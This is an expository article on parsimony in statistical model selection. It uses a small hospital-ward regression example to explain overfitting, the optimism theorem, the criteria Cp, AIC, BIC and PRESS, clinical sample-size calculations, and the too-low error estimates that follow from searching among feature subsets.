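# Parsimony in model selection: fewer features, small datasets and error estimates that are too low

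## What it means to choose a model on little data

In statistics and machine learning, model selection means fitting several candidate models to the same data and keeping the one that scores best. Candidates may differ in their features (input variables, such as a patient's age), their settings, or their type. Parsimony means preferring the model with fewer features or fewer adjustable settings when two models score about equally well. The rule descends from Ockham's razor, named after the fourteenth-century philosopher William of Ockham. *Model Selection* (Guyon, Saffari and colleagues, 2010) describes its most basic form in modelling as allowing only as many free parameters as are strictly necessary.

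Choosing a model is hardest when data are scarce. A score computed from a few dozen cases depends a good deal on chance, and there can be far more candidate models than cases.

### One small case

Suppose the staff of a hospital ward want to predict how many days a new patient will stay. They have records of 50 past patients and, for each patient, 20 measurements from the day of admission: age, temperature, potassium level and so on. A common tool for the job is linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds the results to a constant:

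predicted stay = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₂₀x₂₀

Fitting means finding the 21 numbers b₀ to b₂₀ that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual stays. The fitted rule is an estimator that predicts a patient's stay from their features. The 50 patients provide fewer than two and a half cases for each number.

The estimator's apparent error is the average squared difference between its predictions and the actual values for the 50 patients used to fit its coefficients. Its true error is the average squared difference to expect on new patients from the same ward.

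apparent error = (1/50) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

true error = E[(Y − f(X))²]

Here f is the fitted estimator, xᵢ and yᵢ are the features and the stay of past patient i, and E is the average over all new patients (X, Y) from the same source. The staff care about the true error but can compute only the apparent error. The apparent error is usually lower because the fitting procedure picked the coefficients to make that sum small. This shortfall is called optimism, a word the statistician Bradley Efron used in this sense in 1986, according to *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021).

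The apparent error can be zero even when the model's predictions for new patients are worthless. With 49 features instead of 20, the regression can pass exactly through all 50 stays, even if every feature is a column of random numbers. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* that the apparent error doesn't reveal this problem because the model has already adapted to the noise in the cases used for the check.

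Overfitting means adapting a model to chance patterns in its data to the point where the true error rises. Any group of 50 patients will contain such patterns. Perhaps three patients with low potassium happened to stay long because their families were abroad. A regression that includes potassium will give it a coefficient that reflects this coincidence, and will predict too long a stay for the next patient with low potassium. Leaving features out can cause underfitting. If age really does lengthen stays, a model without age will be wrong about old patients however many records the staff collect.

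Bias and variance put this trade into numbers. Imagine that the staff could draw a fresh set of 50 patients many times over and refit the regression each time. For one particular new patient with features x₀, the prediction would differ from one refit to the next. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, a tutorial for applied researchers, set out the standard decomposition of the expected squared error:

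E[(Y₀ − f(x₀))²] = noise + (average prediction − correct average)² + variance of the prediction

The noise is the variation in stays among patients with identical features, which no estimator can remove. The squared term is the square of the bias, the systematic error that persists across refits. The variance measures how much the prediction varies from one set of 50 patients to another. Dropping a feature typically lowers the variance and raises the bias, so choosing fewer features on little data assumes that the variance will fall by more than the squared bias rises. This decomposition holds for squared error. Similar ideas apply to classification, where the model predicts a category, but there is no single identity of this kind.

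### Choosing among candidates

The staff can include or leave out each of the 20 features, which gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible subsets. They cannot choose among these by apparent error, because adding a feature to a linear regression never raises it, so no subset would have a lower apparent error than the full set. They need another score, called a selection criterion. Some criteria add a penalty for every feature to the apparent error. Others score each model on cases that were not used to fit it.

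Cross-validation tests a model on patients left out of the fit, and it suits a small sample because every patient is used for both fitting and testing. In five-fold cross-validation, the staff shuffle the 50 patients into five groups of ten. They fit the regression to 40 patients, measure its error on the other ten, and repeat this until each group has been left out once. Then they average the five errors. Leave-one-out cross-validation is the extreme form, in which they fit the regression 50 times, each time to 49 patients, and test it on the one left out.

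Even without any selection, the resulting error estimate tends to be slightly too high for a model fitted to all 50 patients, because it comes from models fitted to 40. It also describes the fitting procedure more than the particular model the staff will use. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) defines the estimate's target as the average error over random training sets of a given size, which need not match the error of that one model.

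Researchers still debate the best number of groups. Baygin and colleagues give the common textbook view that leave-one-out usually has low bias but may have high variance. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, proved that no other number of groups gives a lower variance than leave-one-out does, provided the model meets certain reasonable conditions. Their theorem covers the error estimate for a single modelling procedure, but a choice between two subsets depends on the difference between their scores, which can have a different variance.

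Hyper-parameters are settings fixed before fitting begins, such as the strength of a penalty or the number of features allowed. Guyon and colleagues also count the presence or absence of each feature. Sauer and colleagues go further and include decisions such as how to fill in missing values. They warn that researchers who try several ways of preparing their data and keep the one with the best score are tuning hyper-parameters without realising it. Under this broad definition, picking features and tuning a penalty both mean computing the criterion for several settings and keeping the setting with the lowest value.

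### Two levels of overfitting

Overfitting can therefore occur both in fitting the coefficients, as with the potassium accident, and in choosing among the fitted models. Guyon and colleagues call these steps the first and second levels of inference.

Overfitting in the choice of a model is easy to miss because cross-validation looks like a protection against it. Cross-validation does protect against overfitting when the staff fix a subset of features in advance, because the patients used to score the model had no part in fitting it. But the staff are comparing a million subsets on the same 50 patients, and a chance link between potassium and long stays can be present across the whole sample. Some patients who show the link will be in the part used for fitting and some in the part set aside, so a coefficient learned from the first part will appear to work on the second. Subsets that include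 potassium then score well, and the search favours them. The textbook section *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* compares using the same data to guide feature selection and measure performance to fitting a model and then re-predicting its own training set.

Cawley and Talbot's *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010) did the most to draw attention to overfitting in model selection. They define it as lowering the selection criterion past the point where performance on new cases starts to decline. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and has 1,980 citations in Scopus.

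Cawley and Talbot asked whether the search for good hyper-parameters can itself overfit badly enough to matter in practice, and whether common ways of measuring performance hide the damage by producing error estimates that are too low. Their hyper-parameters were mostly classifier settings, and they did not set out to count features. But some of their models had a separate adjustable scale for every feature, which brings the work close to the ward's problem.

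Their reasoning starts from the criterion itself, which is a measurement and so has a bias and a variance of its own, separate from those of the estimator. Write θ for a setting (here, a subset of features), G(θ) for its true error, and g(θ; D) for the score it receives on a sample D. Then, averaging over samples,

E[(g(θ; D) − G(θ))²] = (E[g(θ; D)] − G(θ))² + variance of g(θ; D)

Cawley and Talbot argue that a criterion's bias is relatively unimportant for choosing a model, because only the position of the lowest score counts. If a criterion overstated every subset's error by the same amount, the staff would still choose the same subset as they would with a perfect one. But if a criterion is right on average and varies widely from sample to sample, its lowest score will fall on different subsets in different samples. With 50 patients, such wide variation is likely.

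### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Arguments for parsimony on small datasets tend to conflate two claims. The prediction claim is that, when there is little data, a model with fewer features has a lower true error than a model with more. The reporting claim is that the error estimate published for a selected model is lower than that model's true error.

The lowest cross-validation score can understate a model's true error even when a simpler model would not predict better. Suppose the ward compares 20 models, each with one feature and a true error of 9 squared days (a typical miss of three days). If their cross-validation scores were independent and normally distributed around 9 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the lowest would average about 6.2, and the staff would report that figure for a model whose true error is 9. Real scores computed from the same 50 patients tend to rise and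 fall together, which makes the gap smaller but does not remove it. Choosing the lowest score did no harm here because all the models were equally good, and none was simpler than another. The reported error could also be too low if every candidate used all 20 features and predicted better than any smaller model.

This gap is selection bias, meaning that the score is too optimistic because the model was chosen for scoring well. In its older sense, the term refers to a skewed selection of patients in the records, which is a separate problem.

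Now suppose that, before seeing any data, the staff settle on two models, one with age and temperature and one with all 20 features. They fit both to the 50 patients, test both on 5,000 later patients, and publish both results. They did not select a model using the data, so both published figures are right on average. The model with two features may still predict better, in which case the prediction claim holds without any misreporting. It may also predict worse if many of the 20 features each contribute a little information.

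In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) distinguish the gap between a chosen model's score and its true error from overtuning, which means ending a search with a worse model than one the search had earlier ranked best. Overtuning requires some gap, but a gap can exist without it. They add that a search uses its scores mainly to rank candidates, so an error in the scores' absolute size need not spoil the choice. Overtuning also differs from preferring too many features, since a long search can settle on a model that is too simple.

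What the ward should do depends on which claim is true. If only the reporting claim is true, the staff need a more accurate way to measure error, such as nested cross-validation, which repeats the whole selection inside each training part, but they have no reason to discard features. If only the prediction claim is true, they should use fewer features and can trust their published figures.

### What counts as evidence

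Mathematical theory can show exactly how optimistic an error estimate is and why, but only under stated assumptions, such as a known amount of noise or a list of features fixed beforehand. A real analysis of 50 patients rarely meets these assumptions.

Simulation avoids some of those assumptions because a researcher who writes the program that generates the data can produce unlimited new cases and measure the true error as precisely as desired. Cawley and Talbot chose an artificial problem for this reason. But they also held that such a demonstration is not enough to establish a genuine concern in practice, since the researcher decides how much noise there is and which features matter.

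Public benchmark datasets contain real, irregular data. A model's true error on such data is unknown, so researchers estimate it from cases they set aside, usually over many random splits. Cawley and Talbot prefer a suite of datasets to a single one because a lucky match between one dataset and one method is then less likely to decide the result. Benchmarks can show how large an effect is across typical problems, but those problems may not resemble the ward's, since many have hundreds of cases and few features.

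Evidence from re-examined publications comes closest to ordinary practice. Researchers take a published result, correct a flaw such as selecting features on all the data before cross-validating, and recompute the error. This can show that the errors reported in real papers are too low, and by how much. It provides little evidence of how common the problem is, because researchers tend to re-examine papers they already suspect, and it rarely tests whether a simpler model would have predicted better.

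Testing the prediction claim requires directly comparing simple and complex predictors on small datasets. The weak point of these comparisons is tuning. A complex model with careless settings can lose to a simple one for reasons unrelated to the number of features, and a researcher who tries many versions of the complex model and reports the best score will make it look better than it is.

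## What each extra feature costs

Suppose the ward's staff choose their features before they look at any lengths of stay, then fit one regression. Because they don't compare different sets of features, overfitting happens only in the coefficients. For this case, theory gives the exact amount by which overfitting from each extra feature lowers the apparent error and raises the true error.

### The optimism theorem

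The stay of past patient i is yᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ, where μᵢ is the average stay of all patients with the same features and εᵢ is noise with mean zero and variance σ², uncorrelated between patients. The fitted prediction is ŷᵢ. A second, imaginary group of patients matches the first one for one in their features, and their stays yᵢ′ differ only in their noise. For now, the true error means the expected squared error on this matched group.

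Expanding the squares for patient i gives

E[(yᵢ′ − ŷᵢ)²] = E[yᵢ′²] − 2E[yᵢ′ŷᵢ] + E[ŷᵢ²]

E[(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²] = E[yᵢ²] − 2E[yᵢŷᵢ] + E[ŷᵢ²]

The old and new stays have the same distribution, so the first terms are equal, and the last terms are identical. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 2(E[yᵢŷᵢ] − E[yᵢ′ŷᵢ]). The new stay played no part in the fit, so E[yᵢ′ŷᵢ] is simply μᵢE[ŷᵢ], and the difference becomes 2Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ). This covariance is large when the prediction for a patient depends heavily on that patient's own stay. Averaging over all n patients gives

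expected true error = expected apparent error + (2/n) Σ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

University of Michigan's *Degrees of freedom in (statistical) learning*, a set of course notes, stresses how general this is: it holds for any prediction rule and any set of feature values. Dividing the sum of covariances by σ² gives the degrees of freedom, df, and the result takes its usual form:

expected true error = expected apparent error + 2σ²df/n

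The gap, summed over all n patients instead of averaged, is 2σ² times the degrees of freedom. Tibshirani and Rosset (2016) call this the optimism theorem in *Excess Optimism* and trace the idea to Mallows (1973), Stein (1981) and Efron (1986).

Carnegie Mellon University's *Degrees of Freedom* (2014) covers several cases that show why degrees of freedom work as a count of adjustable numbers. If every patient's predicted stay is the overall average, each patient's own stay has weight 1/n in the prediction. The covariance between each patient's actual and predicted stay is then σ²/n, and the total over all n patients is one degree of freedom. Copying each past patient's stay from the record uses n degrees of freedom. Averaging the stays of the k most similar patients, including the patient, uses n/k.

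Least-squares regression lies between copying and averaging. Each fitted value is a weighted sum of the observed stays, ŷ = Hy, with H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ and X the table of features. The diagonal entry hᵢᵢ, the leverage of patient i, is the weight of that patient's own stay in the prediction, so the covariance between the observed and predicted stay is σ²hᵢᵢ. The degrees of freedom are the sum of the leverages, which is the trace of H. Reordering the product doesn't change the trace and gives (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀX, an identity matrix with one row per column of X. The degrees of freedom therefore equal p, the number of coefficients. The constant b₀ adds one more, which the ward examples below leave out for simplicity.

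### Why a useless feature looks useful

If the regression already includes everything that matters, the expected sum of squared errors is (n − p)σ² on the fitted patients and (n + p)σ² on the matched group. Each additional useless feature therefore lowers the expected sum by σ² on the fitted patients and raises it by σ² on the matched group.

Suppose the staff add a column of dice rolls to their 50 records. As with the potassium accident, least squares gives the rolls a coefficient that reflects chance. That coefficient lowers the apparent error but adds a random amount to every later prediction.

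If σ is 3 days and two features hold all the predictive information, a regression on those two has an expected apparent error of 8.64 squared days and a true error of 9.36. Adding the other 18 features lowers the expected apparent error by 3.24, to 5.4, and raises the true error by the same amount, to 12.6.

If the staff didn't search among features and they know σ², they can correct the reported error by adding 2σ²p/n to the apparent error. The predictions are still worse than those of the two-feature model.

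### New patients have new features

Real patients don't arrive with the same ages and potassium levels as the old ones. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, asked how much this changes the price. They proved that for least squares the expected error on new feature values is never below the error on matched ones, whatever the distribution of the features, as long as the noise is independent of them. For normally distributed features and a correct linear model, their exact result simplifies to

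expected true error = σ²(1 + p/(n − p − 1))

For the ward with 20 features this gives 15.2 squared days, against 12.6 for the matched group. The price per feature also climbs. At 50 patients the first feature costs about 0.19 squared days and the twenty-first about 0.54, while the matched-group formula puts both at 0.18. With 40 features the expected error reaches 49. (Models with more features than cases need a different theory, which a later section takes up.)

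Rosset and Tibshirani tested the formula in simulations with 100 cases and 50 features. It was extremely accurate for normally distributed features and very accurate for uniformly distributed ones, but when features had frequent extreme values, it underestimated the error they add. Laboratory measurements often have such values, so the formula may well underestimate the error of large models on hospital data.

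### When a useful feature is not worth including

A feature that truly affects the outcome also costs σ² to include. The question is whether it brings more than that. Take a standardised feature, meaning one scaled to mean zero and variance one, that is uncorrelated with the others, and let β be its true coefficient. The estimated coefficient has variance σ²/n. Multiplying this by the squared feature values, which add up to n, gives an expected total error of σ². Leaving the feature out shifts each prediction by β times the patient's value, for a total of nβ². So including it pays only if

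nβ² > σ², or n > σ²/β²

With σ = 1 and β = 0.2, the feature is worth including only with more than 25 cases. At ten cases, leaving it out adds 0.4 to the expected total squared error and including it adds 1. At 100 cases, leaving it out adds 4 and including it still adds 1. In the ward, with σ = 3 days, a feature that adds half a day per standard deviation is worth including only with more than 36 patients, and one that adds 0.3 days only with more than 100. The staff should leave the second feature out even though it does lengthen stays.

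The threshold rises if the other features already predict part of the new one. If they predict a share R² of its variation, omitting it adds only nβ²(1 − R²) to the total squared error, while including it still adds σ². With R² = 0.75, the 25 cases become 100. The threshold also rises when the model is used on new patients instead of matched ones. For independent, normally distributed features, Rosset and Tibshirani's formula implies a threshold of σ²/β² + p + 2, where p is the number of other features in the model. The half-day feature is then worth including with more than 38 patients if it is the only feature, and with more than 57 if it is the twentieth. With 50 records, it is worth including only in the first case.

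The staff do not know β, but *Model Selection, Stein Shrinkage, and Model Averaging*, a chapter of an econometrics textbook, derives a rule they can use without it. The chapter compares the error added by estimating K coefficients, which is K in units of the noise variance, with the error λ added by dropping them. For a single feature, λ is nβ²/σ². The natural estimate of λ from the data is too high by K on average, because noise inflates the squared coefficients. Subtracting K corrects this, so the rule "keep the features if λ exceeds K" becomes "keep them if the uncorrected estimate exceeds 2K". For one feature, this means keeping it when its coefficient is more than √2, or about 1.41, standard errors from zero, compared with 1.96 for a conventional 5% significance test.

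This rule is not very reliable on small datasets. In the example, with 25 cases, the estimated coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.2, as large as the coefficient itself, so it has the wrong sign about one time in six.

### Five criteria and what they charge

The common selection criteria turn this reasoning into scores, where the lowest score is best. Let RSS be the sum of squared differences between actual and fitted values, let eᵢ be the individual differences, and let K = p + 1, which counts the noise variance as one more estimated parameter. Logarithms are natural, and constants shared by all models are omitted.

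Cp = RSS/n + 2pσ̂²/n

AIC = n log(RSS/n) + 2K

AICc = AIC + 2K(K + 1)/(n − K − 1)

BIC = n log(RSS/n) + K log n

PRESS = Σ (eᵢ/(1 − hᵢᵢ))²

Mallows's Cp applies the optimism theorem with an estimated noise variance σ̂², usually from the largest model under consideration. It estimates the error on new patients with the same feature values as the patients used to fit the model.

AIC, the Akaike information criterion, estimates how well the fitted model's probability distribution would match fresh data, measured by the log-likelihood. It adds a penalty of 2 per coefficient because estimating a coefficient makes predictions worse by 1 on AIC's scale and makes the fit to the old data look better than it should by another 1. For linear regression with normal noise of known variance, AIC and Cp rank models identically, as the online chapter *Estimating Error* notes.

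AIC is exactly right on average when the noise variance is known. In a small sample, the researcher must estimate that variance from the same residuals that measure the model's fit, and the estimate, RSS/n, tends to be too low. AICc corrects for this, and the correction is exact for linear regression with normal noise if the model includes every feature that matters.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) approximates the probability that a model is the true one, assuming all candidates were equally likely beforehand. It leaves out a term that does not grow with the number of cases, so the omission matters more at 20 cases than at 2,000.

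PRESS, the prediction sum of squares, is n times the leave-one-out cross-validation error. That error estimates the error on new patients, with new feature values, of a model fitted to n − 1 cases. With least squares, the model doesn't have to be refitted, because dividing each patient's residual by one minus its leverage gives the error the model would have made on that patient if it had been fitted without them. PRESS has no explicit penalty for extra features, but they raise the leverages and so inflate the residuals when they are divided.

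The table compares the penalties for adding one feature to a regression that already has five coefficients. The penalty is the amount by which n log(RSS) must fall before a criterion accepts the feature. The last two columns give the chance that a criterion accepts a useless feature when that feature is the only one tried and the noise is normal. The Cp figures take σ̂² from the larger model, and the PRESS figures assume equal leverages.

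| Criterion | Charge, n = 20 | Charge, n = 200 | Useless feature kept, n = 20 | Useless feature kept, n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cp | 2.7 | 2.1 | 18% | 16% |
| AIC | 2.0 | 2.0 | 25% | 16% |
| AICc | 4.9 | 2.1 | 7% | 15% |
| BIC | 3.0 | 5.3 | 15% | 2% |
| PRESS | 2.8 | 2.1 | 17% | 16% |

At 200 cases, four of the five criteria nearly agree and BIC differs. At 20 cases, AICc is the strictest and plain AIC the most lenient, and the difference between them grows quickly with the size of the model. Going from ten coefficients to eleven at n = 20 adds 13.6 to the AICc penalty but only 2 to the AIC penalty. Anyone who uses AIC on a few dozen cases with many features will choose models that are too large.

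A larger penalty per feature does not always improve prediction. At n = 200, with σ = 1 and β = 0.2, leaving the feature out adds 8 to the expected total squared prediction error, while including it adds 1. A researcher using BIC would still drop it roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 8% for AIC.

All these scores are noisy when p is close to n. Rosset and Tibshirani studied a version of Cp that allows for new feature values, and calculated how much its variance rises when the noise variance is estimated rather than known. With half as many features as cases, it rises roughly 16-fold. Even so, in their simulations the version with an estimated noise variance did slightly better than leave-one-out cross-validation in essentially every setting, including those where the true relationship was not linear. According to the textbook chapter, cross-validation has the advantage that its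 justification does not require the noise to have the same variance for every case, as Cp and AIC do. Hospital stays probably violate that assumption, since stays of frail patients are likely to vary more.

### How many features a sample can bear

Researchers apply the criteria after collecting the data, but when planning a study they need to know how many features the sample will support. Many clinical models predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as death or recurrence, by logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability. For such outcomes, the effective sample size is roughly the number of patients in the smaller of the two groups, usually those who had the event. The usual rule of thumb in medicine is at least ten events per feature.

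Riley, Ensor and colleagues set out the problems with the rule, which several of them had used, in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* (2020). The rule comes from simulation studies in the 1990s that looked more at the bias and precision of coefficients than at the accuracy of predictions. Other researchers have since proposed fewer than ten events, or 15, 20 or 50.

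van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016), in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, tried to find out why the simulations disagreed. Of three well-known studies, one supported the figure of ten, one found serious problems mainly between two and four events per variable, and one found that substantial problems could persist above ten. They ran 465 scenarios with 10,000 simulated datasets each and found that much of the disagreement came from a technical choice. In small samples, a feature or a combination of features sometimes separates events from non-events perfectly, and ordinary fitting then fails to settle on finite coefficients. Researchers had different ways of detecting and discarding such datasets, and the discarded ones were those with the strongest apparent associations.

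Their simulations also showed that the error in the coefficients depends on the total sample size and the strength of the true associations, as well as the ratio of events to variables. In the scenarios with two features, the coefficients were too extreme by 8.4% on average at six to ten events per variable and by 2.9% at 20 to 30. Firth's correction, which adds a small penalty to the fit, almost removed the bias at every ratio. These results weaken the evidence for the rule, but they concern the coefficients and don't show how many features give the best predictions.

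Riley and colleagues replaced the rule with a calculation based on overfitting. An overfitted model's predictions are too close to one for high-risk patients and too close to zero for low-risk patients. Multiplying the coefficients by a shrinkage factor S below one pulls the predictions back. In a model of one-year mortality among 394 patients with diabetes starting dialysis, 84 of whom died, the estimated factor was 0.903, and the coefficient for smoking fell from 0.631 to 0.570. But researchers must estimate S from the data used to fit the model, and the estimate is poor in small samples. If a model fits very well by chance, the estimated correction tends to be too weak. Riley and colleagues therefore recommend a sample large enough that the model should need no more than 10% shrinkage.

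The formula behind this step appeared in 2019, when Riley, Snell and colleagues, in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*, started from an approximation for the shrinkage factor:

S = 1 − p/LR

Here LR, the likelihood ratio statistic, measures how much better the model fits than one without features. Useless features alone produce an LR of about p on average, so p/LR is roughly the share of the apparent fit that chance would supply. Rewriting LR in terms of the sample size gives

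n = p / ((S − 1) ln(1 − R²/S))

where R² is the Cox–Snell version of the share of variance explained, at the value the researcher expects in new patients. With 20 parameters, an expected R² of 0.1 and S = 0.9, the answer is 1,698 patients, or 85 per parameter. If the ward wanted to predict a yes-or-no outcome with this much signal, its 50 records would not support a single feature.

The formula also shows why no fixed number of events per parameter works. The 1,698 patients provide 8.5 events per parameter if 10% of them have the event, and 25.5 if 30% do. The largest possible Cox–Snell R² is 0.48 in the first case and 0.71 in the second, so an R² of 0.1 represents a weaker model in the second case, and weak models overfit more. In real examples, Riley and colleagues found that a diagnostic model of Chagas disease needed at least 4.8 events per parameter, while a model of recurrent blood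 clots needed at least 23.

The full procedure has four steps, each of which gives a minimum sample size, and the researcher uses the largest. The steps are to estimate the overall risk to within 0.05, keep the average error in predicted probabilities small, limit shrinkage to 10%, and limit the optimism in a standard measure of fit to 0.05. A model for pre-eclampsia with 30 candidate parameters, an outcome in 5% of women and an expected R² of 0.05 needs 5,249 women. If recruiting that many is impractical, cutting the list to 20 candidates lowers the requirement to 3,500.

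For a continuous outcome such as length of stay, one of the steps requires 234 patients plus one per feature to estimate the size of the noise to within 10%. The ward would need 254 patients for its 20 features. In a worked example on children's fat-free mass, with 20 parameters and an expected R² of 0.9, that step determined the required sample size, although 68 participants would have been enough to limit overfitting.

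The required sample is sensitive to the expected R², which the researcher has to take from earlier studies or guess. Riley and colleagues advise choosing a low value. The limits of 10% and 0.05 are conventions, and a study with too small a sample to meet them may still produce a useful model. *Overlooked and underpowered*, a review of models that predict yes-or-no outcomes from features computed from medical images, found that the median training sample was 268 patients below the minimum, and that having ten events per variable did not guarantee a sufficient sample.

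Riley and colleagues insist on counting every candidate parameter, including those left out of the final model. A feature with three categories, such as tumour grade, takes two parameters, and a nonlinear age effect takes two or more. *Preoperative Inflammatory Markers and Sonographic Free Peritoneal Fluid*, a study of 142 children with appendicitis, had 27 perforations and a final model with three parameters, which gives nine events per parameter. But the researchers had picked the third feature from four ultrasound signs by looking at the outcome, so they counted six parameters and reported 4.5 events per parameter.

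*Peripheral blood T-lymphocyte subsets provide prediction of early postoperative recurrence* reports 136 recurrences of lung cancer and 23 candidate features, or 5.9 recurrences per candidate. The researchers used the outcome data to cut the list to five, recalculated the ratio as 27.2, and concluded that the sample was adequate. Riley and colleagues allow researchers to shorten the list, but only without looking at how the features relate to the outcome. When the outcome guides the choice, the discarded candidates could also have fit the noise, so the number of features kept no longer shows how much the model's performance is overestimated.

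## What searching among features adds

The criteria in the previous section correct the apparent error of a regression whose features the staff fixed in advance. In practice the staff would compute a criterion such as Cp for many subsets and keep the one with the lowest score. Even if Cp is right on average for each subset, the lowest score will on average underestimate the error of the subset they keep.

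### Why the lowest score is too low

From here on, errors are totals over the 50 patients instead of averages, and the staff know the noise variance σ², so Cp is RSS + 2σ²p. Cp(s) is the score of subset s on a given sample, and Err(s) is the subset's true error on the matched group of patients. By the optimism theorem, Cp(s) equals Err(s) on average for any subset fixed in advance.

On any one sample, the lowest score is no higher than the score of any particular subset. Averaging over samples preserves this, so it also holds for the subset with the lowest true error:

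E[min Cp(s)] ≤ min E[Cp(s)] = min Err(s)

Suppose two subsets both have a true error of 100, and each scores 95 or 105 with equal chance, independently of the other. The lower of the two scores is 95 three times out of four and 105 otherwise, so it averages 97.5. The average of the lowest score equals the lowest of the average scores only if one subset has the lowest score in practically every sample.

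Tibshirani and Rosset build their definition of excess optimism on this inequality:

excess optimism = Err(selected) − E[min Cp(s)]

Err(selected) is the expected true error of the whole procedure of searching and then fitting the winning subset. Dividing the excess optimism by 2σ² gives the excess degrees of freedom, the amount by which the procedure's degrees of freedom exceed the average number of features it keeps.

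Combining the two formulas gives

Err(selected) ≤ min Err(s) + excess optimism

Excess optimism is an error in the reported figure, but it also limits how much worse the selected model's predictions can be than those of the best subset. If it is small, the search does little harm, though the selected model may still be close to the best one even when it is large. This limit holds for any criterion that is right on average, including scores on held-out cases and, approximately, cross-validation. Tibshirani and Rosset suspect that excess optimism is never negative, but they proved this only for the families of estimators they studied.

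### Twenty useless features

Suppose that none of the ward's 20 measurements is related to length of stay, that the measurements are uncorrelated in the sample, and that the noise is normal. Because the features are uncorrelated, a feature's coefficient does not depend on which others are in the model, so the search over 1,048,576 subsets reduces to 20 separate decisions.

Let z be a feature's estimated coefficient divided by its standard error. Including the feature lowers the sum of squared errors by z²σ², and Cp keeps it when z² exceeds 2. For a useless feature, z is a standard normal draw, so Cp keeps it with probability 0.157. The staff therefore keep 3.1 of the 20 features on average, and they correctly keep none in only about 3% of samples.

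The features they keep are the ones with large values of z. Averaged over all candidates, counting zero for those that the staff drop, the squared value is

E[z²; z² > 2] = 0.157 + 2√2 φ(√2) = 0.572

where φ is the standard normal density. Over 20 features, the apparent error therefore falls by 11.4σ². The penalty adds back 6.3σ², and the winning Cp score ends up 5.2σ² below the score of the empty model. But the correct coefficients are all zero, so a coefficient that is z standard errors from zero adds z²σ² to the true error. The true error of the selected model is 11.4σ² above that of the empty model.

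The excess optimism is the sum of the two, 16.6σ², or 0.83σ² for every feature the staff considered, including those they dropped. Tibshirani and Rosset note that the statistician Leo Breiman warned of this bias in 1992 and estimated it at roughly 0.84σ² per feature for the same case.

With σ = 3 days, the empty model has a true error of 9 squared days per patient. The staff would report an error of about 8.1 for the model they selected, but its true error would be about 11.1.

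If the staff had picked three of these features before seeing any stays, the true error would have risen by 3σ², and Cp would have been right on average. Using all 20 features would have raised the true error by 20σ². The search therefore predicts better than the full model but worse than a model with no features.

### Why a short list can hide a long search

The selected model has about three coefficients, but its apparent error is as optimistic as that of a regression on 11.4 features fixed in advance. Tibshirani (2014), in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, calls the difference, here 8.3, the search degrees of freedom. He derived an exact formula for uncorrelated features and any acceptance threshold. For p useless features and a threshold of t standard errors, it is

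search degrees of freedom = 2pt φ(t)

The table applies this to the ward's 20 useless features. Because they carry no real signal, the degrees of freedom times σ² is also how much the true error exceeds that of the empty model.

| Keep a feature if its coefficient is more than | Features kept | Degrees of freedom | Degrees of freedom per kept feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard error from zero | 6.3 | 16.0 | 2.5 |
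| 1.41 (Cp) | 3.1 | 11.4 | 3.6 |
| 1.96 (5% significance test) | 1.0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2.58 (1% significance test) | 0.2 | 1.7 | 8.4 |

A stricter threshold reduces the total damage from searching, but each useless feature that passes is more misleading, because it takes a larger chance effect to pass. In Tibshirani's example with 100 useless features, the search degrees of freedom peak at nearly 50, when the threshold is one standard error.

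The staff might instead decide in advance to keep exactly one feature, the one that fits best. Tibshirani cites a 1998 result by Jianming Ye that the degrees of freedom are then the expected value of the largest squared z-score. With 20 useless features to choose from, that is about 4.9, so a one-feature regression found this way has roughly the optimism of a regression on five features fixed in advance.

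Real features are correlated, and no exact formula is available for them. Tibshirani simulated 20 cases with ten features in two correlated groups, where five of the features truly mattered. When best-subset selection kept slightly fewer than three features on average, it used about nine degrees of freedom. Mikkelsen and Hansen (2016), in *Degrees of Freedom for Piecewise Lipschitz Estimators*, proved that best-subset selection with a fixed penalty per feature has more degrees of freedom than the number of features it keeps. They divided the possible outcomes into regions according to which subset is selected. Within a region, the fit is an ordinary regression. When a small change in the data crosses a boundary, the predictions jump towards the data, which increases the covariance between predictions and outcomes.

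The lasso is a regression method that penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients, which sets some of them to exactly zero and shrinks the rest. In Tibshirani's simulation, its degrees of freedom matched the average number of features it kept, as expected in theory for a penalty fixed in advance. The lasso also uses the outcome to choose features, but the shrinkage lowers the optimism by exactly as much as the search raises it.

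Janson, Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Effective Degrees of Freedom*, found that choosing a small subset of features can use more degrees of freedom than fitting all of them. In a simulation with 50 cases and 15 features, the best subsets of several sizes used more than 15, although the researchers tried a few datasets before finding one with a pronounced effect. Their extreme example has two cases and two equally strong features, and the model may use only one feature. Small amounts of noise determine which feature is selected, so the predictions switch between two distant values. With a true effect 10,000 times the noise, the simulated degrees of freedom were about 5,630.

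That number means the apparent error is too low by only about 0.01%, because degrees of freedom measure optimism in units of the noise variance, and a model forced to drop a feature that strong has an error of about 100 million in those units. The example shows, as intended, that degrees of freedom are a poor measure of how complicated a model is, but it does not show that the error of every small subset is badly underestimated.

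For the ward, a three-feature model is parsimonious only if the staff chose it from a small number of models. If they found it by searching all subsets of 20 features, its small number of features is a poor guide to how closely it fits chance patterns in the 50 records.

### Searching in a fixed order

A search can bias the error estimate much less if it compares fewer models. Suppose the staff rank the 20 features before seeing any lengths of stay, perhaps by their importance in earlier studies. They then compare only 21 models: one with no features, one with the first feature, one with the first two, and so on. Statisticians call these models nested, because each contains all the smaller ones.

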